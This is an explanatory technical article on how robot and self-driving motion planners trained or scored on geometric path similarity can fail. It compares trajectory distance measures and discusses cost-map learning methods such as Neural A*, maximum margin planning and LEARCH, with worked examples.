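# How motion planners trained or scored on path similarity fail, and how the failures are detected

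## What does it mean to train or score a planner on geometric similarity?

A motion planner is the part of a robot or self-driving car that computes where the machine goes next, such as a route across a field, the next few seconds of driving, or the movement of an arm towards a cup. *Minimizing Task-Space Fréchet Error via Efficient Incremental Graph Search* (Holladay, Salzman and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the classical problem, in which the planner receives a start and a target and must return a collision-free path between them, possibly the best one by some criterion.

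A good path is hard to define because people who cross a meadow or a busy street follow preferences that nobody has written down in full, such as keeping off wet ground, giving cyclists room and passing oncoming walkers on the usual side. Many planners therefore learn from demonstrations, which are paths or motions recorded from a person or an expert planner for the planner to imitate. A demonstration shows where the demonstrator went but not why. If training or scoring rewards only closeness to that recording, a planner can come close and still cross ground that people avoid, ignore traffic or repeat a memorised arm movement.

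### Two ways to imitate

The direct way to train a planner on geometric similarity is to have it predict the path itself. Engineers collect situations paired with an expert's responses and train a network to reproduce those responses, which is called behaviour cloning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method in cars from early networks that turned a road image into a steering command to current ones that output a whole trajectory. *Less Is More* (Inglin, Frey and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-legged robot with LIMO, a network that takes one colour image and a goal position and returns 50 waypoints covering the next five seconds.

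The indirect method trains a network to produce a cost map, a grid that assigns a number to each patch of ground. A search algorithm then finds the path from start to goal with the lowest total. Training adjusts the numbers until that path resembles the demonstrated one. Ideally, the numbers would reflect traversability, which is how readily a given vehicle or robot can cross a patch of ground.

Hamandi, D'Arcy and Fazli (2018) make the same distinction in *DeepMoTIon* for robots that walk among pedestrians. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward (a cost with the sign flipped) from human paths, and a separate algorithm then looks for the actions that maximise it. Their network maps laser scans directly to a direction and a speed, without inferring a reward.

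Both routes need a number that says how much one path resembles another.

### The distance measures

Let the plan be a list of points $P=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ and the demonstration a list of points $D=(d_1,\dots,d_m)$, and let $\lVert p-d\rVert$ be the straight-line distance between points $p$ and $d$.

Displacement error compares positions at the same moments. It comes as an average (ADE) or as the error at the last moment only (FDE), and both need $n=m$:

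$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i-d_i\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert p_n-d_n\rVert$$

Work on predicting the paths of cars and pedestrians relies heavily on the pair; *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) is a recent example. *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft tracks, states that the two paths must share timestamps, a condition other papers tend to assume without stating. Otherwise the formula could compare a position at two seconds on one path with a position at three seconds on the other.

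The Hausdorff distance drops the clock. Take each point of one path, find the nearest point of the other, and keep the largest of these gaps. Then do the same from the other side and keep the larger result:

$$h(P,D)=\max_{p\in P}\,\min_{d\in D}\lVert p-d\rVert \qquad\qquad H(P,D)=\max\{h(P,D),\,h(D,P)\}$$

It matters that the distance is measured in both directions. Suppose the demonstrator walks along a corridor, turns into a side aisle, comes back and continues. A plan that stays in the corridor lies entirely on the demonstrated path, so $h(P,D)=0$, and only $h(D,P)$ reflects the missing aisle. Holladay and colleagues reject the one-way distance because a path can skip large sections of its reference and still satisfy it.

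A single stray point can fix the Hausdorff distance. The modified Hausdorff distance softens this by averaging the nearest-point gaps in each direction before it takes the larger value:

$$\text{MHD}=\max\Big\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{d\in D}\lVert p-d\rVert,\;\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\in D}\min_{p\in P}\lVert p-d\rVert\Big\}$$

To bring back order without bringing back the clock, one needs an alignment. An alignment $A$ is a sequence of index pairs $(i,j)$ that begins at $(1,1)$ and ends at $(n,m)$. At each step one index or both move forward by one, and neither ever moves back. The discrete Fréchet distance takes the largest gap along an alignment and looks for the alignment that makes this gap smallest. Dynamic time warping (DTW) does the same with the sum of the gaps:

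$$F(P,D)=\min_{A}\max_{(i,j)\in A}\lVert p_i-d_j\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{DTW}(P,D)=\min_{A}\sum_{(i,j)\in A}\lVert p_i-d_j\rVert$$

The Fréchet distance is usually explained with a man walking his dog, each following a separate path. Both may change speed but neither may turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. *Path Similarity Analysis* (Seyler, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used the Fréchet and Hausdorff distances to compare how proteins change shape. It points out that the Fréchet distance is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance and can be far larger when one path doubles back.

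The measures can disagree widely about the same pair of paths. In one example, the demonstration visits 0, 1, 2 and 3 m along a line, one point per second, and the plan visits the same points in reverse. Every point has an exact match on the other path, so Hausdorff and modified Hausdorff are both 0, and a car scored on Hausdorff distance alone would get a perfect score for driving in the wrong direction. At matching times the gaps are 3, 1, 1 and 3 m, which gives an ADE of 2 m and an FDE of 3 m. Fréchet distance is also 3 m, because any alignment must start by pairing 0 m with 3 m and no gap is larger. The smallest possible DTW total is 8 m, which results from pairing the points in step.

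Now suppose the plan follows the correct path but waits a second at the start. The demonstration visits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 m, and the plan visits 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 m. This time, only ADE is nonzero.

| Measure | Reversed plan | Late plan | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 2 m | 0.6 m | whether the error is one of place or of timing |
| FDE | 3 m | 0 | everything before the last point |
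| Hausdorff | 0 | 0 | order, direction, timing, and all gaps but the largest |
| Modified Hausdorff | 0 | 0 | order, direction, timing; long paths dilute one large gap |
| Discrete Fréchet | 3 m | 0 | timing, and all gaps but the largest |
| DTW (summed) | 8 m | 0 | timing; the sum also grows with the number of points |

Whether a delay should count depends on the task. A delay hardly matters on a route across a field, but it is the main concern when a car pulls out in front of a lorry.

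The choice of measure often changes little. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers for 11 simulated human-like bodies to follow 13 recorded motions, and scored them by same-time distance, DTW and discrete Fréchet. The three scores ranked the bodies almost identically. But those controllers were rewarded for following the recordings closely, so few were likely to run a motion backwards or leave out a part. The measures diverge on plans that get the order, timing or extent of a motion wrong.

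None of the six measures depends on what lies under the path, because each is computed only from the points of the demonstration and the plan. Suppose a demonstration has four points along a straight track, and two plans run parallel to it, one a metre to the left over mown grass and the other a metre to the right through a ditch full of water. Each plan has an ADE, FDE, Hausdorff, modified Hausdorff and Fréchet distance of 1 m and a summed DTW of 4 m. Scores that add semantics (what things are and what they mean for the task) have to get that information from another source.

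### How a distance becomes a training loss

A geometric-similarity objective is a training loss or score that depends only on the distance between the planned path and the demonstrated one. Such an objective is easy to define for a network that outputs waypoints. Inglin and colleagues train LIMO with an L2 loss, which penalizes the gap between each predicted waypoint and its demonstrated counterpart. The slope of the loss gives the direction to shift each waypoint, and backpropagation, the standard way of passing such corrections back through a network, uses it to adjust the network's weights.

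The loss used to train a planner need not match the metric used to score it. Hamandi and colleagues penalise the squared error in speed at each moment and, separately, the mismatch in direction. Two people in the same crowd may choose slightly different headings, so the direction target is a bell curve centred on the recorded person's heading, which penalises small deviations less than large ones. They had to set the curve's width by trial because the data hold only one person's choice for each situation. After training, they score the robot's whole path against the person's using DTW and the squared distance between the two positions at each moment.

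Cost maps pose a harder problem because a search makes discrete choices. A small change to one cell's cost either leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged or switches it to another route, so there is no useful gradient to train on. Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020) found a way around this in *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search*, and later off-road work has adopted it.

1. A convolutional network, the encoder, receives the map or image together with the start and goal positions. It outputs a guidance map with a price for every cell.
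2. An A* search runs over these prices. From the cells it could visit next, it repeatedly picks the cell $v$ with the smallest $g(v)+h(v)$, where $g(v)$ is the price paid to get there and $h(v)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go, taken from the grid alone. Each picked cell joins a list of searched cells.
3. Picking a minimum has no useful slope, so the method computes a weight for every candidate cell, proportional to $\exp(-(g(v)+h(v))/\tau)$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best cell. On the forward pass the search takes the cell with the largest weight, just as ordinary A* would. On the backward pass the method treats this hard choice as if it had passed the weights through unchanged, which restores a slope.
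4. Once the search reaches the goal, the searched cells form a grid $S$ of zeros and ones. The demonstrated path forms another such grid, $\bar D$. The loss is the mean absolute (L1) difference between them over all $N$ cells:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert S-\bar D\rVert_1}{N}$$

5. The correction flows back through every step of the search into the encoder, which changes its prices.

Suppose a grid has 32 by 32 cells and the demonstrated path covers 30 of them. The search selects 50 cells, 25 of them on the path. It misses 5 path cells and includes 25 cells off the path, so 30 of the 1,024 cells differ and the loss is about 0.029.

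This loss compares the demonstration with every cell the search examined, not just the final path, so it rewards examining fewer cells as well as following the demonstrated route. Yonetani and colleagues intend both. The loss counts cells rather than measuring distance, so a search that runs alongside the demonstrated path one cell away gets the same loss as an equally long one twenty cells away. This makes it a cruder measure of closeness than ADE or Fréchet distance, but like them it ignores terrain, since an extra cell adds $1/N$ to the loss whether it holds short grass or a pond.

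How much that blind spot matters depends on where the demonstrations come from. In most of the experiments, the maps were mazes and city plans with obstacles marked, and the examples were shortest paths found by Dijkstra's algorithm, a classical exact search, so shape was all there was to learn. A further experiment used drone videos of real places, with pedestrians' recorded paths as the examples and no obstacles marked. The encoder was meant to infer from colour and texture where people can walk. The planned paths were compared with the real ones by chamfer distance, which averages nearest-point gaps, much like modified Hausdorff distance. On new videos of familiar places, the average distance was 16.1, against 152.2 for an earlier method that treats the search as a black box. At unfamiliar places, the figures were 37.4 and 134.3. In sample images, the planned paths keep to roads. These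 results are good evidence that the method imitates walkers closely, but weaker evidence about what the values the encoder assigns to the map represent, because the training loss and the test score both measured only position.

Bhatt, Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) reproduced the maze results in a reproducibility report with the same title as the original paper. They rebuilt the planner and reported results within 3.2% of the original. That figure is consistent with the combined score for path quality and search effort, but individual figures differed more. On the larger tiled mazes, the rebuilt planner found the shortest path in 75% of cases, compared with 63% in the original. They did not repeat the pedestrian experiment.

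*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) notes that training through the search requires a differentiable planner, which rules out the kinodynamic planners common off road. Kinodynamic planners respect a vehicle's limits on speed and turning.

### Geometric objective, geometric input, geometric planner

"Geometric" has several meanings in this literature, and a failure under one looks a lot like a failure under another.

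A geometric objective is defined by the loss or score, so it is separate from geometric input, which depends on the sensors. A robot that has only laser scans or an elevation map detects the shape of its surroundings but not what they are made of. Inglin and colleagues write that tall grass and bushes then count as solid obstacles, while puddles and loose gravel can pass as safe. Such a robot may fail to cross a lawn even if its designers chose the loss well. Geometric planning without learning also differs from training on a geometric objective, because an engineer writes the cost function by hand and a search or optimiser minimises it over a map of shapes, without any demonstrations.

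LIMO contains all of these. Its loss is geometric, but its input is a colour image, so the network receives the information that separates grass from a wall. Most of its training examples come from a planner that works on elevation maps. That planner tries many sequences of velocities and favours those that keep rough ground, distance to the goal and effort low. A trained network estimates the roughness from height alone. The planner produced about 1.29 million training paths, and human operators produced some 113,000. Inglin and colleagues report that the planner's maps may class the edge of a cliff as safe, and that LIMO still has trouble with cliff edges. The bad labels probably caused this trouble. If so, the defect began in a map that records only shape and reached the network through its training examples, and a better measure of distance between paths would not have fixed it.

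A planner can have some of these properties without the others. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) trains off-road cost maps with the Neural A* loss but includes a map of terrain classes in the input. The pedestrian imitator of Hamandi and colleagues learns from people and receives only laser scans and a target. Holladay and colleagues' planner has a purely geometric objective but involves no learning. It searches for arm movements that minimize the Fréchet distance between the hand's path and a reference path.

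That last design is appropriate when the reference path is the task, as when a robot welds a seam or writes on a whiteboard, because staying close to the path is then success by definition. Problems arise when the path is only the result of pursuing some other aim, such as staying dry or not hitting anyone. Adding a camera to a shape-only robot supplies information about that aim, but training does not favor using the information if the loss is just as low without it.

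### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives a recorded situation and outputs a plan, which is scored on how well it matches what the expert did next but is never carried out. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner acts and then has to respond to the situation its actions produce. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-loop tests take few resources to run and need no simulator, but they never show how a model handles the results of its own errors. Full closed-loop tests of driving models do, but for safety they can only be run in simulation.

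Some tests fall in between. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, queries the planner only once and rolls its plan forward for four seconds among other road users who repeat their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays the other road users, but it generates new sensor views from the tested car's current position. For any such test, it helps to ask what controls the other traffic and where the planner's next view comes from.

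Guan and colleagues give structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. An open-loop test covers only the situations an expert got into, whereas a planner in control drifts into others. Scoring by distance to one recorded path also penalizes alternatives that were just as good. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a plan into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that, in some scenarios, the default controller of one popular benchmark overrode the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

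Open-loop testing and scoring on path similarity are separate choices, though driving research often pairs them. Hamandi and colleagues put a simulated robot in the place of one recorded pedestrian, let it walk to that person's destination, and then measured how far its path strayed from the person's. They also counted collisions. Inglin and colleagues scored single plans without executing them, but they scored for collisions and for reaching the goal. Moving a planner into a simulator therefore does not by itself fix the problems with a geometric score. If a robot in closed loop walks through a flower bed half a metre from where the gardener walked, the score still records only an error of half a metre.

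## Why can a planner match a path without learning what the path avoided?

When people walk around a flower bed, their paths bend to avoid it. Given enough of those paths and camera images that show the flowers, a planner can learn to avoid flower beds, and some planners do. Others learn a shortcut, a rule that earns a good loss or score without using the information the task requires. On open ground, the obvious shortcut is to head straight for the goal. On a road, extrapolating the car's own speed and steering often comes close to what the driver did next.

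Four arguments explain why a geometric-similarity objective can let a planner learn shortcuts. They do not all apply to the same planners, and each fails under some conditions.

### Rare decisions weigh little

Suppose the straight line to the goal is right in nine scenes out of ten, and in the tenth a flower bed lies across it. Planner A stays within 0.1 m of the demonstrator in the nine easy scenes, but in the tenth it crosses the bed and errs by 1.0 m. Planner B always goes round the bed but is less precise, erring by 0.25 m everywhere. The averages are

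$$\text{A}:\ \frac{9\times 0.1+1.0}{10}=0.19\text{ m}\qquad\qquad \text{B}:\ 0.25\text{ m}$$

Planner A scores better, although it ignored the only thing in the ten scenes that required a decision. With these errors, A scores better whenever beds appear in fewer than one scene in six.

The ranking depends on how heavily the loss weights large errors. Many training losses square the distance, which reverses the ranking because A's mean squared error is 0.109 and B's is 0.0625. But if beds appear in only one scene in twenty, A's error drops to 0.0595 and A ranks first again. So a squared loss has the same problem, but only for rarer decisions.

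A third planner that goes round the bed and errs by just 0.1 m everywhere would beat both A and B under either loss. The argument therefore needs a trade-off, in which limited data, training time or network size forces a choice between precision in common scenes and correctness in rare ones. In training, the bed scene supplies about half of A's total error and 92% of its squared error, so a squared loss strongly penalises A's mistake there. But with only a handful of bed scenes to fit, the network could remove the error by memorising those places and learn nothing about flowers. On balance, the argument is stronger against choosing between finished planners by their average error than against training on that error.

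An early experiment showed a related gap between average accuracy and route quality. As a baseline for their own method in *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained a classifier to predict which neighbouring patch of ground a demonstrated route would enter next. It was typically right 70–85% of the time, yet its routes matched the demonstrations poorly. Even at 85% accuracy per step, a 20-step route would be entirely correct only about 4% of the time if errors were independent. The experiment does not isolate the effect of rare decisions, because one wrong step also takes the classifier to places that no demonstration covered, and the team found it hard to design good inputs for it.

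### Distance is blind to consequence

The same half-metre offset from the demonstrated path gets the same score, and the same correction during training, whether it puts the vehicle on a pavement or in a ditch. For a squared loss, the gradient at a planned waypoint $p$ with demonstrated counterpart $d$ is $2(p-d)$, which depends only on the size and direction of the offset.

A planner trained this way can still learn to avoid ditches. If a thousand demonstrators keep out of them and the network's input shows where they are, the paths with the lowest expected distance from the demonstrations keep out of them too. The planner gets this information from the demonstrations, since the loss contains none about ditches. But the loss cannot influence whether the planner's remaining errors take it into a ditch.

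Suppose the demonstrator always walks 0.5 m from the edge of a ditch. A planner aiming for the same line lands 0.6 m to one side or the other, equally often, so it ends up in the ditch half the time. A more careful planner with the same scatter aims 0.2 m further from the ditch. It lands either 0.4 m towards the ditch or 0.8 m away from it, and never falls in. Its average distance from the demonstration is still 0.6 m, so a score based on plain distance rates the two planners equally. Its mean squared error is higher, at 0.40 m² instead of 0.36 m², so a squared loss rates the careful planner worse.

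If the planner could follow the demonstrated line to within a few centimetres, it would not need to learn what the line avoided. Learning this matters most where errors are large compared with the room available, as on a narrow track or beside a kerb.

Scores for recognising terrain have a similar weakness. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) points out that confusing two kinds of vegetation may hardly affect a vehicle's driving, while confusing soft plants with rigid obstacles, even very rarely, can affect it a great deal. Adding terrain labels to a score therefore does not help much if the score counts every labelling mistake equally.

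A designer can put consequences into the loss by hand. Ratliff and colleagues describe marking particular choices as poor, so that their method has to separate the demonstrated path from them more clearly. They also describe requiring the cost of one kind of ground to be at least twice that of another. Both techniques require someone to know already which ground is bad.

### Averaging two good paths can give a bad one

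Demonstrators pass a pond 3 m to the left of its centre or 3 m to the right, equally often, and nothing in the planner's input indicates which side the next one will take. The planner must output a single path. If it passes the pond at a sideways position $x$, measured from the centre, its expected squared error there is

$$\tfrac12(x-3)^2+\tfrac12(x+3)^2=x^2+9$$

The error is 9 in the middle of the pond and 18 on either of the routes that people took, so training on this loss favours a path through the pond, which nobody took. Unlike the failure with the flower bed, this one does not depend on a shortage of data, and more demonstrations only make the estimate of the middle more precise.

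This argument depends on squaring the error. With plain distance, the expected error is 3 m at every position between the two routes, so the middle ties with the sides. If 60% of people go right, the expected distance is lowest on the right-hand route, while the expected squared error is lowest 0.6 m right of centre, which is still in the water. The problem also disappears if the input reveals which side a person will take, for example because people going to the boathouse always keep left.

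*Differentiable Gaussian Process Motion Planning* (Bhardwaj, Boots and Mukadam, 2019) discusses a related problem. Two paths with the same ends belong to the same homotopy class if one can slide continuously into the other without passing through an obstacle, so the left and right routes round the pond belong to different classes. The paper notes that when equally good paths lie in different classes, the learner may settle in one class and the expert in the other, and penalising the mismatch may then be "excessively conservative". At the pond, a planner that goes left when the recorded person went right has a squared error of 36, though its route is just as good. Squared error can therefore penalise a good path as well as favour a bad one that averages the two routes. Both faults come from treating one of several good paths as the only correct one.

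Their planner, dGPMP2, starts from a path and repeatedly adjusts it to make it smoother and keep it clear of obstacles. The balance between those aims matters a great deal, and small changes in it can move the result into another homotopy class. A network therefore sets the weight on obstacle avoidance separately for each point of the path and each round of adjustment. To train the network, Bhardwaj and colleagues add a task loss to the imitation loss:

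$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\theta^e-\theta\rVert^2+\mathcal{F}_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{obs}}$$

$\theta^e$ is the expert's path and $\theta$ is the planner's. The smoothness term penalises jerky motion. The obstacle term is zero while the robot stays at least a set safety distance from obstacles, and it grows as the robot comes closer or enters one. $\lambda$ sets the obstacle term's weight. At the pond, the imitation term is 9 lower for the middle route than for the side routes, so the extra terms must add more than 9 to the middle route's total before a side route has the lower total. They can only if the planner's map marks the pond as an obstacle. If the map records water as free space, the obstacle term stays at zero and the middle route still has the lowest total.

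Bhardwaj and colleagues did not train a version without the task loss, so their experiments do not directly measure how much it helps. They used a simulated round robot on flat maps with every cell marked free or occupied. On a mixture of two obstacle layouts, dGPMP2 found a collision-free path in 67% of problems, compared with 63% and 64% for two hand-tuned versions with fixed weights. Each hand-tuned version beat dGPMP2 on the layout that suited its settings.

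Another solution is to use a multimodal model, which represents several possible answers and commits to one, instead of making a single best guess. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions several families. Some divide movements into discrete types and choose among them. Energy-based models score candidate movements, and the policy takes one with a good score. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a plausible movement, so different noise can lead to different routes. An accurate model of any of these kinds goes around the pond to the left or right instead of through the middle.

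Diffusion models can still fail when demonstrations vary too much. Luo and colleagues trained one to stack cubes with a simulated arm, and varied how differently the hand approached its target across demonstrations. Some variety helped, but too much reduced success. They suggest that the model picked the wrong approach or blended incompatible ones. This is plausible, but they did not measure blending.

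A model can also choose a side without having learned about water. A model that goes 3 m left or 3 m right with equal probability reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, but at a pond that extends 4 m from its centre, it would go into the water whichever side it chose.

Planners that search a cost map don't average different routes together, because the search returns one connected route. Their training can still suffer if it treats a single recorded path as the only good one. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell suggest in *Learning to Search* that when the expert considers two or more separate corridors equally good, training should accept a route through any of them.

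### Many cost maps explain the same path

A cost-map planner has a different problem. Training searches for costs that give the demonstrated path the lowest total cost, and many sets of costs do that. In the extreme case, a cost of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including the demonstrated one. A small constant cost is nearly as uninformative. It makes the shortest path optimal, so it fits every scene in which the demonstrator walked straight to the goal, which is nine scenes out of ten in the flower-bed example.

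This problem has been present since the start of inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper in the field, begins by describing all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward.

Maximum margin planning excludes the zero solution by requiring the demonstrated path to win by a clear amount. It works as follows.

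1. Each patch of ground $x$ has a list of features $f(x)$, such as its height, slope and colour. Its cost is a weighted sum of them, $c(x)=w^\top f(x)$, and the cost of a path is the total over its patches. Training has to find the weights $w$.
2. A loss field $\ell(x)$ is 0 on patches that the demonstrated path crosses and 1 everywhere else. Adding it up along another path counts the patches where that path departs from the demonstration.
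3. The demonstrated path $D$ must be cheaper than every alternative $P$ by at least that count:

$$\sum_{x\in D}c(x)\ \le\ \sum_{x\in P}\big(c(x)-\ell(x)\big)$$

4. There may be far too many alternatives to check, but if the condition holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. To find that path, the method subtracts $\ell$ from the cost map and runs the ordinary planner on the result. The subtraction makes departures from the demonstration artificially cheap.
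5. If the planner's path breaks the condition, the method compares the features along the two paths. It raises the weights of features that are more common on the planner's path and lowers the weights of those more common on the demonstration. Then it plans again.

Silver and colleagues point out that if every cost is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is negative for any path that leaves the demonstration, so the condition fails. A margin alone would not be enough, because multiplying all the weights by a large number turns even a tiny advantage into a large one. The method therefore keeps the weights small. It also penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, since some demonstrations cannot meet the condition under any weights.

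An example with only two routes shows the difference the margin makes. The demonstrated route crosses eight patches of grass. The direct route crosses four of those patches and two patches of flower bed. Each patch starts at a cost of 1, so the demonstrated route costs 8 and the direct route 6. The demonstrated route has four more grass patches, and the direct route has two more bed patches. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights, the first update therefore lowers the cost of grass by 0.4 to 0.6 and raises the cost of bed by 0.2 to 1.2. Both routes now cost 4.8, and without a margin, learning could stop at this tie. Two patches on the direct route are not on the demonstrated one, so the margin requires the demonstrated route to cost at least 2 less. A second update lowers grass to 0.2 and raises bed to 1.4, which brings the demonstrated route to 1.6 and the direct route to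 3.6.

LEARCH, short for "learning to search", keeps this loop but doesn't require the cost to be a weighted sum. In each round it labels the features of patches on the planner's path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1. It then trains an ordinary regression model on these labels, adds a small multiple of the model's output to the logarithm of the cost, and takes the exponential to get the new cost. The exponential keeps costs positive, as A* and similar searches require. Ratliff and colleagues usually replace the all-or-nothing loss field with one that rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 away from it, so that near misses need only a small margin.

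The form of the cost function can matter as much as the margin. In one test from *Learning to Search*, the only features were smoothed versions of a grey satellite image. When the cost was a plain weighted sum of these features, it varied so little that the planner in effect took the shortest path. With an exponential cost function and the same features, the planner followed the expert's preferences on held-out terrain after six rounds of training. A planner can therefore default to the shortest path because its cost function is too limited, even when its training objective rules out a zero cost.

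The margin rules out one useless answer but does not identify the right one. In the two-route example, with grass at 0.2, bed costs of 1.4 and 140 both satisfy the condition but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. At 1.4, crossing two patches of bed costs as much as crossing 14 patches of grass, so a planner would walk through the flowers to avoid a longer detour. At 140, it would accept a detour of up to 1,400 patches. The demonstration shows only that the gardener thought a short detour worthwhile. Unless a designer adds something to it, the loss field does not determine the bed cost either, because it too depends only on where the demonstrated path lies.

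If the map also has a gravel yard that neither route touches, gravel does not appear in the condition at all, so its cost could be 0.2 or 20. Updates in LEARCH come only from features on the demonstrated path and on the planner's current path. A regression model extends these updates to the rest of the map, and its prediction for gravel depends on how closely the supplied features of gravel resemble those of grass or flowers. The undetermined costs are those of kinds of ground that neither path crossed, regardless of distance. Grass a kilometre away gets the same cost as grass underfoot if its features are the same. If the planner's path cuts across the yard during training, the cost of gravel rises, but only until that shortcut is no longer the lowest-cost route.

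Later methods that pass a learning signal back through a search have a similar gap. *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) trains a network to set costs from labelled surroundings such as cars, sidewalks and road lanes. At each recorded moment, the method finds the lowest-cost route to the goal for each available move and compares the resulting choice with the expert's. A location's cost receives a learning signal only if one of those routes passes through it. The planner treats all moves as equally likely where the search never went. In Neural A*, any two sets of costs that lead the search through the same cells have the same loss.

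Designers sometimes set the cost of unvisited states by convention. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) describes earlier work on highway driving that pushed this cost towards zero to reduce stray patterns in the cost maps. That may give a cleaner map, but it also gives unknown ground a low cost, so a later search could route a path through it. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) learns costs from a vehicle's own driving rather than by matching paths. Its cost map likewise covers only ground the vehicle has driven over, so its planner adds a separate height map to avoid tall obstacles.

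Even costs that the demonstrations do constrain can vary with the training procedure, so they don't simply reflect the demonstrator's view of the ground. Silver and colleagues consider a person who gives some obstacles a much wider berth than necessary on uniform grass. No positive cost for grass makes that longer path the lowest-cost one, so each update lowers the cost of grass further towards zero, which the margin was meant to exclude. Their remedy balances the total weight of the labels that raise costs against that of the labels that lower them. In their illustration, it raised the cost of grass by about 12% with the same three demonstrations, and the planner could then reproduce a path it had previously missed. In another illustration, two recorded paths ran slightly too close to some trees. When the method replaced each path with the lowest-cost path in a narrow corridor around it,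 the average cost of the trees tripled without any new demonstrations.

The harm this does depends on what the planner has to decide and how varied the demonstrations are. Silver and colleagues point out that where there are only clear obstacles and free space, a wide range of costs leads to nearly the same behaviour. The exact costs begin to matter when the planner must choose between routes through bushes, grass and open ground. Cao and colleagues show that for noisy demonstrators, who usually take the better option but sometimes a worse one, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward that a single environment leaves ambiguous.

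Even one path can be informative if the features are good. In the 2006 paper, Ratliff and colleagues trained their method on a satellite image, once with a path that followed a road and once with a path that kept to the trees. On a part of the map not used in training, the first planner kept to the road and the second kept to the trees. In both cases, the colour features separated the ground the demonstrator wanted from the ground they avoided, and the demonstrated path was not simply the shortest one.

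## What do cost maps learned from driven off-road routes leave out?

A vehicle crossing several square kilometres of open country has no lanes to follow, so it must choose between tracks, grass, brush and slopes. The relative values its cost map assigns to these determine its route. Such values are easy to obtain from recorded drives, because people upload them in large numbers and nobody has to label the terrain by hand.

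### Trailblazer and its path loss

Viswanath and colleagues built Trailblazer to plan routes longer than a vehicle's own sensors can see. It uses satellite images and airborne lidar, which measures the shape of the ground with laser pulses, to compute maps of height, slope, the strength of the returning laser light, and terrain class. A separate network assigns the terrain classes. Oddly, it labels paved surfaces non-traversable, along with woody plants, but labels ploughed fields traversable. The cost network can correct for this if enough demonstrations use pavement, since it learns costs from the routes and not from the names of the classes.

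Viswanath and colleagues trained Trailblazer with the Neural A* loss, which counts the cells where the search and the demonstrated route differ. On simulated drives, the lowest validation loss was 0.0256 and the test loss was 0.0213. They take the test loss as a sign that the model predicts routes effectively. They then retrained it on GPS tracks from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made world map, but report no loss for that version.

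Trailblazer's loss of 0.0213 means that the path found by search and the driven route disagreed on about 2% of the cells. A route covers so few cells that even a grid with none selected can have a low loss. On a grid 100 cells wide, a fairly direct route across the map takes up about 100 of the 10,000 cells, so an empty grid would have a loss of about 0.01, lower than Trailblazer's. On a grid 32 cells wide, the empty grid's loss would be about 0.03, higher than Trailblazer's. The paper gives neither the grid size nor the loss of any simple alternative, such as a straight line, so we can tell little from the figure about what the map learned. Trailblazer also guided vehicles in North Carolina, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, but the account of those runs doesn't report distances, errors or interventions.

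### Training on a corridor

*Learning Traversability-Aware Global Planners for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, July 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, uses more data and runs no search inside the training loop. Its dataset combines 299 scenes, covering about 1,244 km² of desert, grassland, forest, mines and mountains, with 1,130 km of human driving recorded by GPS and cut into routes of 200 m to 1.5 km. The validation routes come from scenes not used in training.

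For each pixel, the network outputs the probability that a person's route from the given start to the given goal passes through it, and a traversability between 0 and 1. The planner uses only the traversability, setting each pixel's cost to one minus that value. The path output therefore affects the planned route only through the layers that both outputs share.

The main loss acts on the path output. Pixels within five pixels of a recorded track count as positive examples, and all other pixels count as unknown, because ground that nobody drove on may still be good. This is positive-unlabelled learning. If $\pi$ is the share of pixels that truly belong to a usable corridor, the loss is

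$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}=\pi R_P^{+}+\big(R_U^{-}-\pi R_P^{-}\big)$$

$R_P^{+}$ is the average penalty on driven pixels for a low path probability. $R_U^{-}$ is the average penalty over all pixels for a high path probability. Some of those pixels are good ground, so the loss subtracts their expected share of the penalty, estimated from the driven pixels as $\pi R_P^{-}$. Suppose a tenth of all pixels are good ($\pi = 0.1$) and the network gives driven pixels a path probability of 0.86. The penalty for calling a driven pixel "not path", $R_P^{-}$, would be about 2.0. If the average penalty over all pixels is 0.30, the subtraction leaves 0.10, and the network is penalized only for high probabilities on ground that looks different from a corridor. If this difference falls below zero, training reverses its sign and pushes it back up.

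The correction assumes that driven ground is a representative sample of all good ground, but drivers keep to tracks. A dry meadow that nobody crossed does not look like a track, so the loss still lowers its path probability. Like the Neural A* loss, this loss depends only on where people drove.

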